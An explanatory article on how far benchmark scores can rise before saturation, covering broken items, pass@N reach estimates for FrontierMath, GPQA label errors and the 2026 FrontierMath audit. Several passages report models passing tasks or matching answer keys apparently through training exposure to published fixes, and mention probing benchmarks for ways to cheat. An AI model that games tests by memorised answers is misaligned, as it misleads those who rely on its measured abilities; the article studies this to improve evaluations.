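# Estimating how high a benchmark score can go before calling the benchmark saturated

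## What limits a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare AI models. Each *item* consists of a question, its recorded answer and the rule for grading replies, and a model's score is the share of items on which it earns credit. If a model scores 52%, some of the missing 48% may come from items that are too hard for it, and some from *broken items*, which nobody can score fairly because the recorded answer is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or incomplete, or the grading program has a fault. Estimating how much higher scores can go requires knowing how the 48% divides between the two, because a better model can earn the points on hard items but may earn nothing on broken ones even with a perfect answer.

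Epoch AI, a research organisation funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, runs AI benchmarks and collects results from others. Its article *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* identifies Greg Burnham as the leader of its benchmarking team. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Burnham tried to work out that division for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

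### FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond

More than 60 mathematicians helped to develop FrontierMath, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) say in *FrontierMath* that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The problems are new and unpublished, and a program can check every answer, which is usually a large integer or a symbolic expression. This format makes guessing nearly useless, and reviewers looked for problems that a solver would have a 1% chance of getting right without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random subsample still found errors in about one problem in 20.

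The first version of FrontierMath (v1) had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Tiers 1–3 held 300 of them, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as ranging from undergraduate level to the level of an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 held the other 50, which are research-level problems. Epoch AI published 12 problems as samples and computes scores on the rest, 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. A model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, and each problem earns one point or none. On 12 June 2026, a corrected version (v2) that changed 42% of the problems replaced v1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

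An AI developer may have seen a benchmark's unpublished problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, it can see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the rest.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its main set has 448 questions and its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field tried to answer each one. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, using the web and spending more than half an hour on it on average. They got 34% right, a little above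 the 25% expected from random guessing.

David Rein, GPQA's first author, explains in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post on New York University's website, how questions were chosen for Diamond. Both specialists had to answer a question correctly, or one had to answer correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to get it wrong. The specialists agreed with the recorded answer on 65% of the full, unfiltered set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely used leaderboard, reports that 65% as the figure for Diamond, which makes the subset look far less reliable than its selection rule implies.

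### The validity ceiling and reach

The *validity ceiling* is the score a perfect solver should expect, given the broken items. It depends on the benchmark, so it stays the same across model releases until someone repairs or removes those items. Rein calls it the "accuracy ceiling" and estimates it from agreement among experts. Agreement on the full GPQA collection is 74%, counting experts who admitted their own mistakes as agreeing. For Diamond, Rein puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%, probably near the top of that range, because an expert would have had to reach a wrong recorded answer by accident.

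*Reach* is the share of items that current models can solve at least once in many tries. It rises as models improve. Burnham measures it because if a model finds the right idea once in 30 attempts, its successors will probably find it more reliably. In October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1–3 scored 29%, but across all runs, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once.

The 48% in the opening example has at least three parts: items the model can solve but happened to miss, sound items beyond any current model, and broken items. More training may recover the chance misses without adding any mathematical ability. Solving the sound items beyond current models would take a more capable model, and the broken items need correcting. Burnham points out that reach is a useful measure only where guessing fails. On a four-option test, a model that guessed often enough would eventually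 match every recorded answer, including the wrong ones.

Technical failures also lower scores, and they count towards neither limit. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tiers 1–3, errors in the connection to Google's service kept 10 of the 290 attempts from completing. Epoch AI marked them as incorrect after at least ten retries each. Grok 4 lost 8 of its 48 Tier 4 attempts in a similar way, on a run that scored 2%. Rerunning the test can fix such losses, so it makes sense to check for them before attributing lost points to the model or the items.

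### How an item breaks

Truong (2025) introduces *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a study of nine widely used benchmarks, and sorts faulty questions into three groups: ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading faults. For example, a grading program may expect "4" and reject "4.00". Burnham describes errors in FrontierMath similarly, as a fatal ambiguity in the problem statement or a problem in the answer key or the checking program.

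The statement of PLD1, a public FrontierMath problem, contained an error that Epoch AI corrected in January 2026. Before the correction, several models answered 281718171540, which Epoch AI notes in its changelog was the right answer to the problem as printed. The recorded answer was for the problem the author had meant to set, so a model that solved the printed problem correctly got zero.

A table of scores doesn't show whether a zero comes from a failure at mathematics or from a flawed problem statement. The models' replies can help distinguish the two. Separate mistakes rarely lead to the same twelve-digit number, so when several models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the problem statement is worth rechecking.

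Epoch AI did not change the old PLD1 scores, because the public problems serve only as illustrations. The same update also corrected two private Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved replies and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had an error in its statement, so the saved replies did not answer the corrected problem. Epoch AI had to rerun every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected version.

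It can be hard to tell a bad question from a bad grader. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real software and hidden tests then check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. One could call the description incomplete or the tests too strict, but the item counts as faulty either way because it rejects correct work.

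### From error rate to ceiling

A short formula ties these pieces together:

S = (1 − e)a + e·m

Here S is the expected score, e is the *error rate* (the share of items that are broken), a is the model's accuracy on sound items, and m is its chance of matching the recorded answer on a broken item. Sound items make up 1 − e of the test, so they contribute (1 − e)a to the score, and broken items contribute em.

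The same 52% score can reflect very different success rates on the sound items, depending on how many items are broken. We assume for now that the model never matches the record on a broken item, so m = 0. If 10% of the items are broken, they account for 10 of the 48 missing points, and the model has solved 52 of every 90 sound items, or 58%. If 40% are broken, they account for 40 of the missing points, and the model has solved 52 of every 60 sound items, or 87%.

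Setting a = 1 turns the formula into the validity ceiling, since a perfect solver gets every sound item right:

ceiling = 1 − e + e·m = 1 − e(1 − m)

If e = 10%, the rate Burnham assumed for FrontierMath as a cautious figure, and m = 0, the ceiling is 90%. Setting m = 0 suits a benchmark whose answers are large integers. On a four-option test, a solver who can only guess at the broken items has m = 25%, which raises the ceiling to 92.5%.

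The 25% applies only to questions where the fault leaves a solver with no reason to prefer one option. If the right answer is among the four options but the key marks a different one, a perfect solver picks the right answer every time and never gets the point, so m is again zero. With an error rate of 10%, a perfect solver who knows nothing about the key could therefore expect to score anywhere from 90% to 92.5%, depending on the mix of faults.

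### When a model matches a wrong answer

Real models can do better than chance on broken items, for example if they have seen the answer key. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests failed any solution without a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not require. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway, along with the software version that introduced it, which suggests that the model had learned about the published fix in training. GPQA carries a similar risk. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search of very large collections of web text, found GPQA entries quoted as examples in blogs and papers. Most of the benchmark entries it found online, across all the tests it covered, appeared with their answers.

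One way to test whether a model has memorised wrong answer keys is to correct the keys and score the same model again. A model that has memorised the old key will keep giving the old answer, so its accuracy on the corrected items should fall. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) ran this test on the task of choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence, and accuracy did not fall. The paper treats this as evidence against memorisation, but not as proof.

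OpenAI can see the solutions to some FrontierMath problems but not others. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see and 42% of the held-out problems. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI reports that neither difference was statistically significant. These results give no good reason to think that access to the solutions raised the score, but Tier 4 has only 20 held-out problems, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

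A model can also match a wrong answer key without having seen it, by making the same mistake as the question's author or by working out what the author meant. Rein cites a GPQA physics question that misuses the term "Kraus operators", which describe how noise changes a quantum state. One expert reviewer objected to the question, but another accepted the recorded answer and remarked that a solver could find it by checking which options met the necessary mathematical conditions. Rein argues that if question writers' errors are predictable, models that score above the ceiling are increasingly getting better at predicting those errors; this may be a useful skill, but it isn't the scientific knowledge the test was meant to measure.

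The clearest measurements of this effect come from older image-recognition systems. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a statistical method to flag suspect labels in ten standard datasets and then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. On the mislabelled images, larger models agreed with the wrong label more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected label less often. In the formula, m was higher for the models that looked stronger. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings on the two datasets they studied most closely, because wrong labels were fairly rare there. But on ImageNet, a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled images would have put a small network, ResNet-18, ahead of the larger ResNet-50.

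It is less certain whether today's language models share their examiners' mistakes to the same degree, but they do share mistakes with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at four-option questions that two models had both answered wrongly. If the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed substantially more often than that, and agreement was highest among the more accurate models. On 46 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that all four models tested got wrong. Those six questions might be broken in the way PLD1 was, or the models might share the same misconceptions, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

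GPT-6 Astra holds the top score on GPQA Diamond at 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis. The formula limits e(1 − m) to 3.7% at most, even if the model answered every sound question correctly. At most about 5% of the questions are broken if m is 25%, but as many as 15% could be if m is 75%. The score puts a tight limit on the error rate only if m is known, and finding m requires checking the broken questions one at a time.

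## Running models many times to see what they can solve

Researchers can measure what models are able to solve by running them on a benchmark many times, which takes less expert labour than counting broken items. Burnham did this for Epoch AI in October 2025 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath v1. The main experiment was 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5. Burnham then counted every problem that any model had solved in any run Epoch AI had on file.

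### GPT-5's 32 runs

*Pass@N* is the share of items that a model solves at least once in N runs, so pass@1 is the ordinary score. The table shows how pass@N rose with N for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. Gains are in percentage points.

| Runs (N) | GPT-5, pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent, pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
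| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | not run | |

With a 29% chance of solving each problem on each run, GPT-5 would have solved 50% of the problems in two runs and practically all of them in 32. It solved far fewer because its runs mostly solved the same problems.

Each time the number of runs doubled, GPT-5's gain was about one percentage point smaller than the last. Burnham extrapolated that going from 32 to 64 runs would add another 0.5 points and further doublings would add nothing. That gives about 47%, which Burnham rounded up to a cap "below 50%" in case the gains continued for longer than the pattern suggested.

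Earlier research had suggested that extra runs would raise scores much more. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran older models up to 10,000 times per problem and found that pass@N often rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling of N. On a sample from MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% with 100 tries and 98.4% with 10,000. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern on FrontierMath, every doubling would have added 5.4 points, as the first did, and it would have solved 56% of the problems in 32 runs and all of them in roughly 9,000.

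Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where such slow, steady growth comes from. A model with success rate p on an item fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, the model will almost certainly solve the item within 50 tries, but if p is 0.1%, it may need thousands. On a benchmark with many such hard items, the model keeps solving new ones over thousands of tries. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as N grows, pass@N approaches one minus the share of items the model has no chance of solving. A cap below 50% would therefore mean that GPT-5 has no chance on more than half of FrontierMath.

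### How far the curve extrapolates

Thirty-two runs can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that n runs per item determine pass@N, the chance of at least one success in N tries, only up to N = n. Beyond that point, different mixtures of easy and hard items generally fit the same results but imply different pass@N curves. Raising this limit requires more runs per item, and adding items doesn't help. In public data with 16 runs per item, the share of items still unsolved after 1,000 tries was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst.

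GPT-5's results give a rough upper limit on how many items more runs could solve. Going from 16 to 32 runs cut the unsolved share from 55.2% to 53.8%, a reduction of about one-fortieth. The remaining items are harder on average, so each further 16 runs should remove at most the same fraction. Ignoring chance variation, pass@64 can then be no higher than about 49%, which fits Burnham's cap, but pass@1,000 could be close to 90% at the same maximum rate.

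Burnham also tested extra tries directly by running GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems, drawn at random from those no model had solved. It solved none of them. Burnham took this as evidence that GPT-5 would not solve many of the unsolved problems if given 100 more tries at each.

Whether the result also counts against rarer successes depends on how rare they are. Burnham's own example is a problem that takes ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and needs about 709 tries for an even chance. Burnham would still count such a problem as within reach. If all ten sampled problems were like this, the 1,000 further tries would produce at least one solve with probability

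1 − (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 62%.

The check would find no solutions 38% of the time even if all ten problems were solvable. If the success rate were higher, at 1 in 300 per try, it would find none only about 4% of the time.

Ten problems is also a small sample. Of the 290 problems, 125 had not been solved by any model. Suppose GPT-5 could reliably solve 25 of those 125 with 100 more tries, which would raise the share of the benchmark it can solve by almost nine percentage points. A random sample of ten from the 125 would miss all 25 about one time in ten.

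Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, offer a better way to spend the extra tries. Their method gives the next try to the item with the fewest successes so far, and among ties to the one with the fewest tries. It then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters α and β, to the success rates across items. The forecast follows from the fit, where B is the beta function:

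pass@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

They checked the forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, and their own forecasts were the most accurate. Fitting a line to the pass@N curve and extending it did badly, often predicting success rates above 100%.

The beta distribution assumes that every item has some chance of success, so the forecast always climbs toward 100% as the number of tries grows. The method is therefore useful for predicting pass@1,000 but unsuitable for finding a cap, especially on a benchmark with broken items that no model can solve. Even at 1,000 tries, the forecast can be badly wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh found that a beta forecast made after smoothing the observed success rates understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85.

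### From 57% to 70%

Other models might solve problems that GPT-5 can't, so Burnham pooled 127 runs: the 32 runs of GPT-5, 16 of ChatGPT Agent, 20 of o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model), one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and 58 others of various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

The models mostly solved the same problems. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two of them. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group did, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14. Burnham attributes ChatGPT Agent's result to web search, which no other system in the pool had and which should help with problems that require adapting an obscure result. That is plausible, but Burnham had not yet tested the same model with and without search.

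Burnham then estimated how far the 57% could rise if all these models kept running.

| Step | Points added | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in any run so far | 57 | 57% | Measured |
| More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | 7 | 64% | Extrapolated from their curves, assuming that they solve different new problems |
| More runs of all the other models | 6 | 70% | Guess that they have as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent |

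Assuming that the models would solve different new problems probably makes the total too high, because their past solves overlap so much. The extrapolation may make it too low. Burnham assumed that each gain would be about one point smaller than the last, so ChatGPT Agent's gain of 4.0 points would be followed by gains of 3, 2 and 1, or 6 points in all. But a pattern in which each gain is five-sixths of the last fits the model's gains about equally well, and the remaining gains would then add up to 20 points.

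GPT-5's latest gains shrank by about 30% per doubling. At that rate, it would gain only another 3.5 points and level off just under 50%. Using both figures in Burnham's sum raises the total from 70% to about 100%. With gains that large, the models would almost certainly solve some of the same problems, so 100% isn't credible either, but the data are consistent with a cap well above 70%.

Burnham divided the remaining problems into faulty ones and ones out of reach by assuming that 10% of all the problems were faulty. This was meant to be cautious, since Epoch AI had originally estimated 7% and in October 2025 knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. The resulting split was 70% within reach, 10% faulty and 20% out of reach. However, Epoch AI later addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

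If a model never matches the recorded answer to a problem, repeated runs can't show whether the problem is too hard or the answer key is wrong. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 times on each of 128 GSM8K problems, it solved all but one at least once, and the one it never solved had a wrong answer key.

Broken items also weaken the ten-problem check. If 10% of FrontierMath's problems were broken and unsolved, all 29 of them would be among the 125 that Burnham drew from, so about two of the ten were probably broken. The 200 tries on those two could not succeed. In the ten-step example, the chance of at least one success would then fall from 62% to 54%.

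Some broken items are counted as solved. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code. More runs give a model more chances to pass such a test by luck, and pass@N counts the task as solved if any run passes.

### Token budgets, tools and newer models

What a model can solve also depends on how long each attempt can be. Epoch AI's standard set-up allowed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per problem. GPT-5 exceeded that limit on 3% of problems and scored 25%. With a limit ten times as high, which Burnham used for all 32 runs, it never exceeded the limit and scored 29%. Epoch AI made the higher limit standard in November 2025, after more models had started to hit the old one. Because of a software bug, Burnham's runs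 also used GPT-5's medium reasoning setting instead of the high one. The high setting might have raised the cap by a few points.

Results from many short attempts don't always show what a longer one would achieve. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tested this on 57 olympiad problems that required full proofs. They used results from short attempts to predict success in attempts up to eight times as long, treating each extra stretch of reasoning as a fresh try. The method worked well for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

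The prediction method worked less well for Claude Opus 4.8, which kept benefiting from extra time to turn a workable strategy into a complete proof. To measure that benefit separately, the researchers gave the models a sketch of a correct strategy, at most 25 words long, and recorded how soon the models finished the proof. Adding these measurements to the prediction method cut its error for Claude from 7.2 to 2.9 solved attempts out of 171.

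Tools can let a model skip some of the work a problem was meant to require. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of that work. Epoch AI reports that the problem's author hadn't known of the preprint.

New models can make an estimate of reach out of date within months. By October 2025, all models together had solved nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 19%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best single run had scored 13%, and two runs of GPT-5 Pro had together solved 17%. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% in a single run, far more than all models combined had solved by October. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* puts the pooled total after that run at 17 problems, or 35%. After the tests of GPT-5.4, the total was 20 problems, or 42%. An estimate of reach therefore needs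 a date and a list of the models, tools and token budgets behind it.

### Why the method fails on multiple-choice tests

On a four-option question, random guesses miss 16 times in a row with probability 0.75^16, or 1%, so guessing achieves a pass@16 of 99%. Burnham's method would therefore count nearly all of GPQA Diamond as solvable by random guessing.

Even a small chance of guessing correctly adds up over many attempts. At the 1% threshold that FrontierMath's reviewers used, at least one of 32 guesses would be correct more than a quarter of the time, though the real chance per guess is usually far lower.

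*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of guessing on a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers among them. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@N of 100% within 8,192 tries. The paper proposes counting an item only if the model solves it in at least a set fraction τ of its tries, a measure called Cover@τ. On a four-option test, setting τ well above 25% would exclude most lucky guesses. It would also exclude the rare successes that Burnham was looking for, because a model that works out an answer once in 30 tries is right less often than one that guesses.

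Another option is to make guessing harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combines the answer options of several questions into one list. With five four-option questions and a shared list of 20 options, the chance of guessing any one answer falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A model that guesses 16 times would still get that answer right at least once 56% of the time. Giving credit only when the model answers all five questions correctly lowers the chance to about 1 in 1.9 million per try. That is low enough for repeated runs, but a single broken question can then invalidate the whole group. If 10% of questions are broken, about 41% of the groups would contain at least one.

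## Finding and counting the broken questions

Some items remain unsolved by every model after repeated runs, and someone has to examine them to learn whether they are hard or broken. The most direct way to measure the error rate is to have experts recheck a random sample. If the rate is near 10%, they need to check about 140 items to estimate it within five percentage points.

The margin of error assumes that the experts catch every fault. In practice, they catch only a share s of the broken items, and they wrongly flag a share f of the sound ones. The share they report, q, is then

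q = e·s + (1 − e)·f, which gives e = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose reviewers report faults in 5% of a sample and never raise a false alarm. The true error rate is 5% if they catch every fault, but 10% if they catch half. An auditor can measure the share of faults that reviewers catch by adding items with known faults to the sample and counting how many of them the reviewers find.

Experts can also regrade the models' answers. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, notes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Yale physicists regrade answers to leading physics benchmarks, and concluded that many of the evaluations were broken and that the models were already close to saturating the benchmarks.

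### Checking the items that models fail

If faults are rare, experts who check a random sample will mostly be checking sound items, so many auditors start with the items that every model fails. In a pool of 23,250 items, the MMGist team identified 695 that every model failed and found 27.8% of those, or about 193, to be defective.

Those 193 items are 0.8% of the pool, which is a lower limit on the error rate because the search misses any broken item whose recorded answer was matched by at least one model. If just 1% of the other 22,555 items were broken, that would add 226 items, more than doubling the total. The 27.8% rate doesn't apply to the whole pool either, because broken items are much more common among the items that every model failed than elsewhere.

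*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, shows how large that difference can be. Claude Opus 5.5 audited questions from three groups without knowing which group each question came from or how any model had answered. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answer key, then re-examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

| Group | Questions checked | Flags that survived | Share |
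|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models fail | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models succeed (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Auditing only the universal failures would have found faults in 61% of them. The zero in the last row doesn't rule out faults in that group, since a group with an error rate of 5% would still produce no faults in a sample of 60 about one time in 20. The auditor was also a language model, so it may well share any misconception that led all twelve models to match a wrong key.

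When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a stronger sign of a broken question than when they simply get it wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Experts could settle 63 of those questions, and the key was wrong on all 63.

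This signal still misses most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 keys among the questions, and the answers of all twelve models contradicted only 34 of the original keys, or 40%. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. That estimate leaves out ambiguously worded questions with defensible keys.

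A smaller majority is also less reliable. In the medical study, there were 94 questions that all twelve models failed and on which at least eight gave the same answer. The audit upheld the key on 35 of them, so the models had probably made the same mistake more than a third of the time.

### Statistical flags and AI auditors

*Fantastic Bugs* looks for broken items using the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. The method assumes that a model's average score summarises its ability, so stronger models should usually do better than weaker ones on any given item. It flags items that break this pattern for expert review, and experts confirmed up to 84% of the flags. That figure doesn't measure how many broken items the method missed. The method also needs some models to answer an item correctly and others to fail it, because an item that every model fails has no pattern to analyse.

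Published error rates can be hard to compare because auditors count different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found 2% of MMLU Math questions and 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. A solver can probably still reach the recorded answer on most of those GSM8K questions, despite their faults. Brown and colleagues' model matched the recorded answer on 127 of 128 GSM8K problems. If 42% of the recorded answers were unreachable, about 54 of those problems should have stayed unsolved.

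AI auditors can read every item, including the ones that models solve, and they are cheap enough that Auto Benchmark Audit covered 168 benchmarks. They also find faults that careful people missed. Human reviewers had spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, and the developers had used an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. *Every Benchmark Is Broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 still found weak tests. The model read each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and rated how well the tests covered the task.

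A weak test accepts wrong work, so it raises scores and can't be found by studying failures. In the score formula, m is close to 1 for such an item, and the validity ceiling barely changes.

Repairing or replacing a benchmark doesn't guarantee a lower error rate. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, based on a review by human-supervised AI agents and a separate check by human annotators.

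### The FrontierMath audit

Before 2026, estimates of FrontierMath's error rate ranged from the 5% in Epoch AI's early second review to Burnham's cautious 10%.

OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Epoch AI started an independent audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible faults and mathematicians then reviewed them one by one. On 11 May 2026, it announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and said it believed most of the flags were valid. The final count, published with v2 a month later, was higher.

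| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All scores rose, but the rankings stayed similar. GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score went from 35% to 73%.

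The corrections explain most of that increase, but probably not all of it. GPT-5.5 originally solved 17 of the 48 private problems (35%), and it solved 30 of 41 (73%) on v2, a gain of 13. The audit corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. Even if GPT-5.5 failed all 12 before the corrections and solved all 12 afterwards, at least one more success must have come from elsewhere, most likely chance variation between runs. Removing seven problems also raised the percentage, because 17 successes would be 41% of the smaller set.

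OpenAI had a stake in the outcome. It commissioned and owns the original 300 questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also reported the excess errors, and one of its models helped screen for them. However, a competitor's model did the same screening, and mathematicians did the final review. The corrections also didn't put OpenAI in first place. When v2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

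Later results support the corrected answer keys. 量子位 reports that by September 2026, AI models had solved every problem in Tier 4 v2 at least once. A model is unlikely to produce a wrong twelve-digit answer that happens to match a wrong key. This evidence is stronger for the problems the audit didn't change, because the screening models may have helped find the new answers to the others. The last problem to be solved came from Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Pantone said earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, but GPT-6 Astra's successful solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

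### Why the early reviews found so few errors

The early reviewers must have missed most of the errors, because a small sample can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about three times in 10,000. If the problems they sampled had the same error rate as the final set, the reviewers caught about one error in eight.

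The most likely reason is that the problems are hard. A reviewer who follows the author's solution can check each step without noticing that the printed question omits a condition the author took for granted. Solving the problem from the printed text alone would expose the omission, but that can take a specialist hours or days.

When FrontierMath appeared, models could not yet identify its broken problems. The best of them solved less than 2% of the problems, so they failed nearly all the sound ones too, and a failure did not help show which problems were broken.

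By 2026, a model's failure on a problem was much stronger evidence that the problem was broken. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. If it solved 85% of the sound problems in v1 and none of the broken ones, it failed about 9% of the whole set because the mathematics was too hard and 43% because the problems were broken. Broken problems would account for about five in six of its failures. This may also be why OpenAI noticed the errors during ordinary testing.

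While people believed the error rate was low, they might not have reviewed the problems even when a strong model failed them. At an error rate of 7%, by the same reasoning, broken problems would account for only about a third of GPT-5.5's failures.

### What the audit does to the 70% estimate

Burnham estimated that 70% of the questions in Tiers 1–3 were within reach, 10% were faulty and 20% were out of reach. The audit raised the faulty share to 43%, and GPT-5.5's scores on the two versions show how much those errors mattered. If the model solved 85% of the 57% of v1 questions that were sound, and never matched the answer key on a faulty one, it should have scored about 49%. It scored about 52%.

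The three extra points suggest that GPT-5.5 matched the recorded answer on about 8% of the faulty problems, though chance variation could also explain them. Some problems may have been loosely worded but still led most solvers to the intended answer. We therefore calculate that v1's validity ceiling was between 57% and about 60%, rather than the 90% that Burnham's assumption implied, so a score of 52% was already close to the most a perfect solver could expect.

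The same correction changes how to interpret the October 2025 results, when 125 of the 290 private problems remained unsolved by any model. If faults were as common among the private problems as in the full set, about 124 of the 290 were faulty. The number of faulty problems among the 125 depends on how often at least one model in the pool had matched a faulty problem's recorded answer. The table gives our calculation for several such rates, with Burnham's assumption in the first row.

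| Faulty problems in total | Share that some model "solved" | Unsolved because broken | Unsolved but sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (Burnham's 10%) | 0% | 29 | 96 |
| 124 | 0% | 124 | 1 |
| 124 | 8% | 114 | 11 |
| 124 | 25% | 93 | 32 |
| 124 | 57% | 53 | 72 |

The last row assumes that the models solved faulty problems as often as sound ones, which is hard to reconcile with how much the scores rose after the corrections. The 8% comes from a single model's score, and a pool of 127 runs had more chances to match a faulty key, so the true share is probably higher. If it is 25%, about three-quarters of the problems that looked too hard for AI were broken.

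A reach of 70% is now hard to defend as a measure of mathematical ability. Only 57% of the problems were sound, so the other 13 points would have to come from faulty ones, and models would need to match the recorded answer on at least 30% of those. The models may well have been able to solve nearly all the sound problems already, even though the 70% figure made it look as if many hard ones remained.

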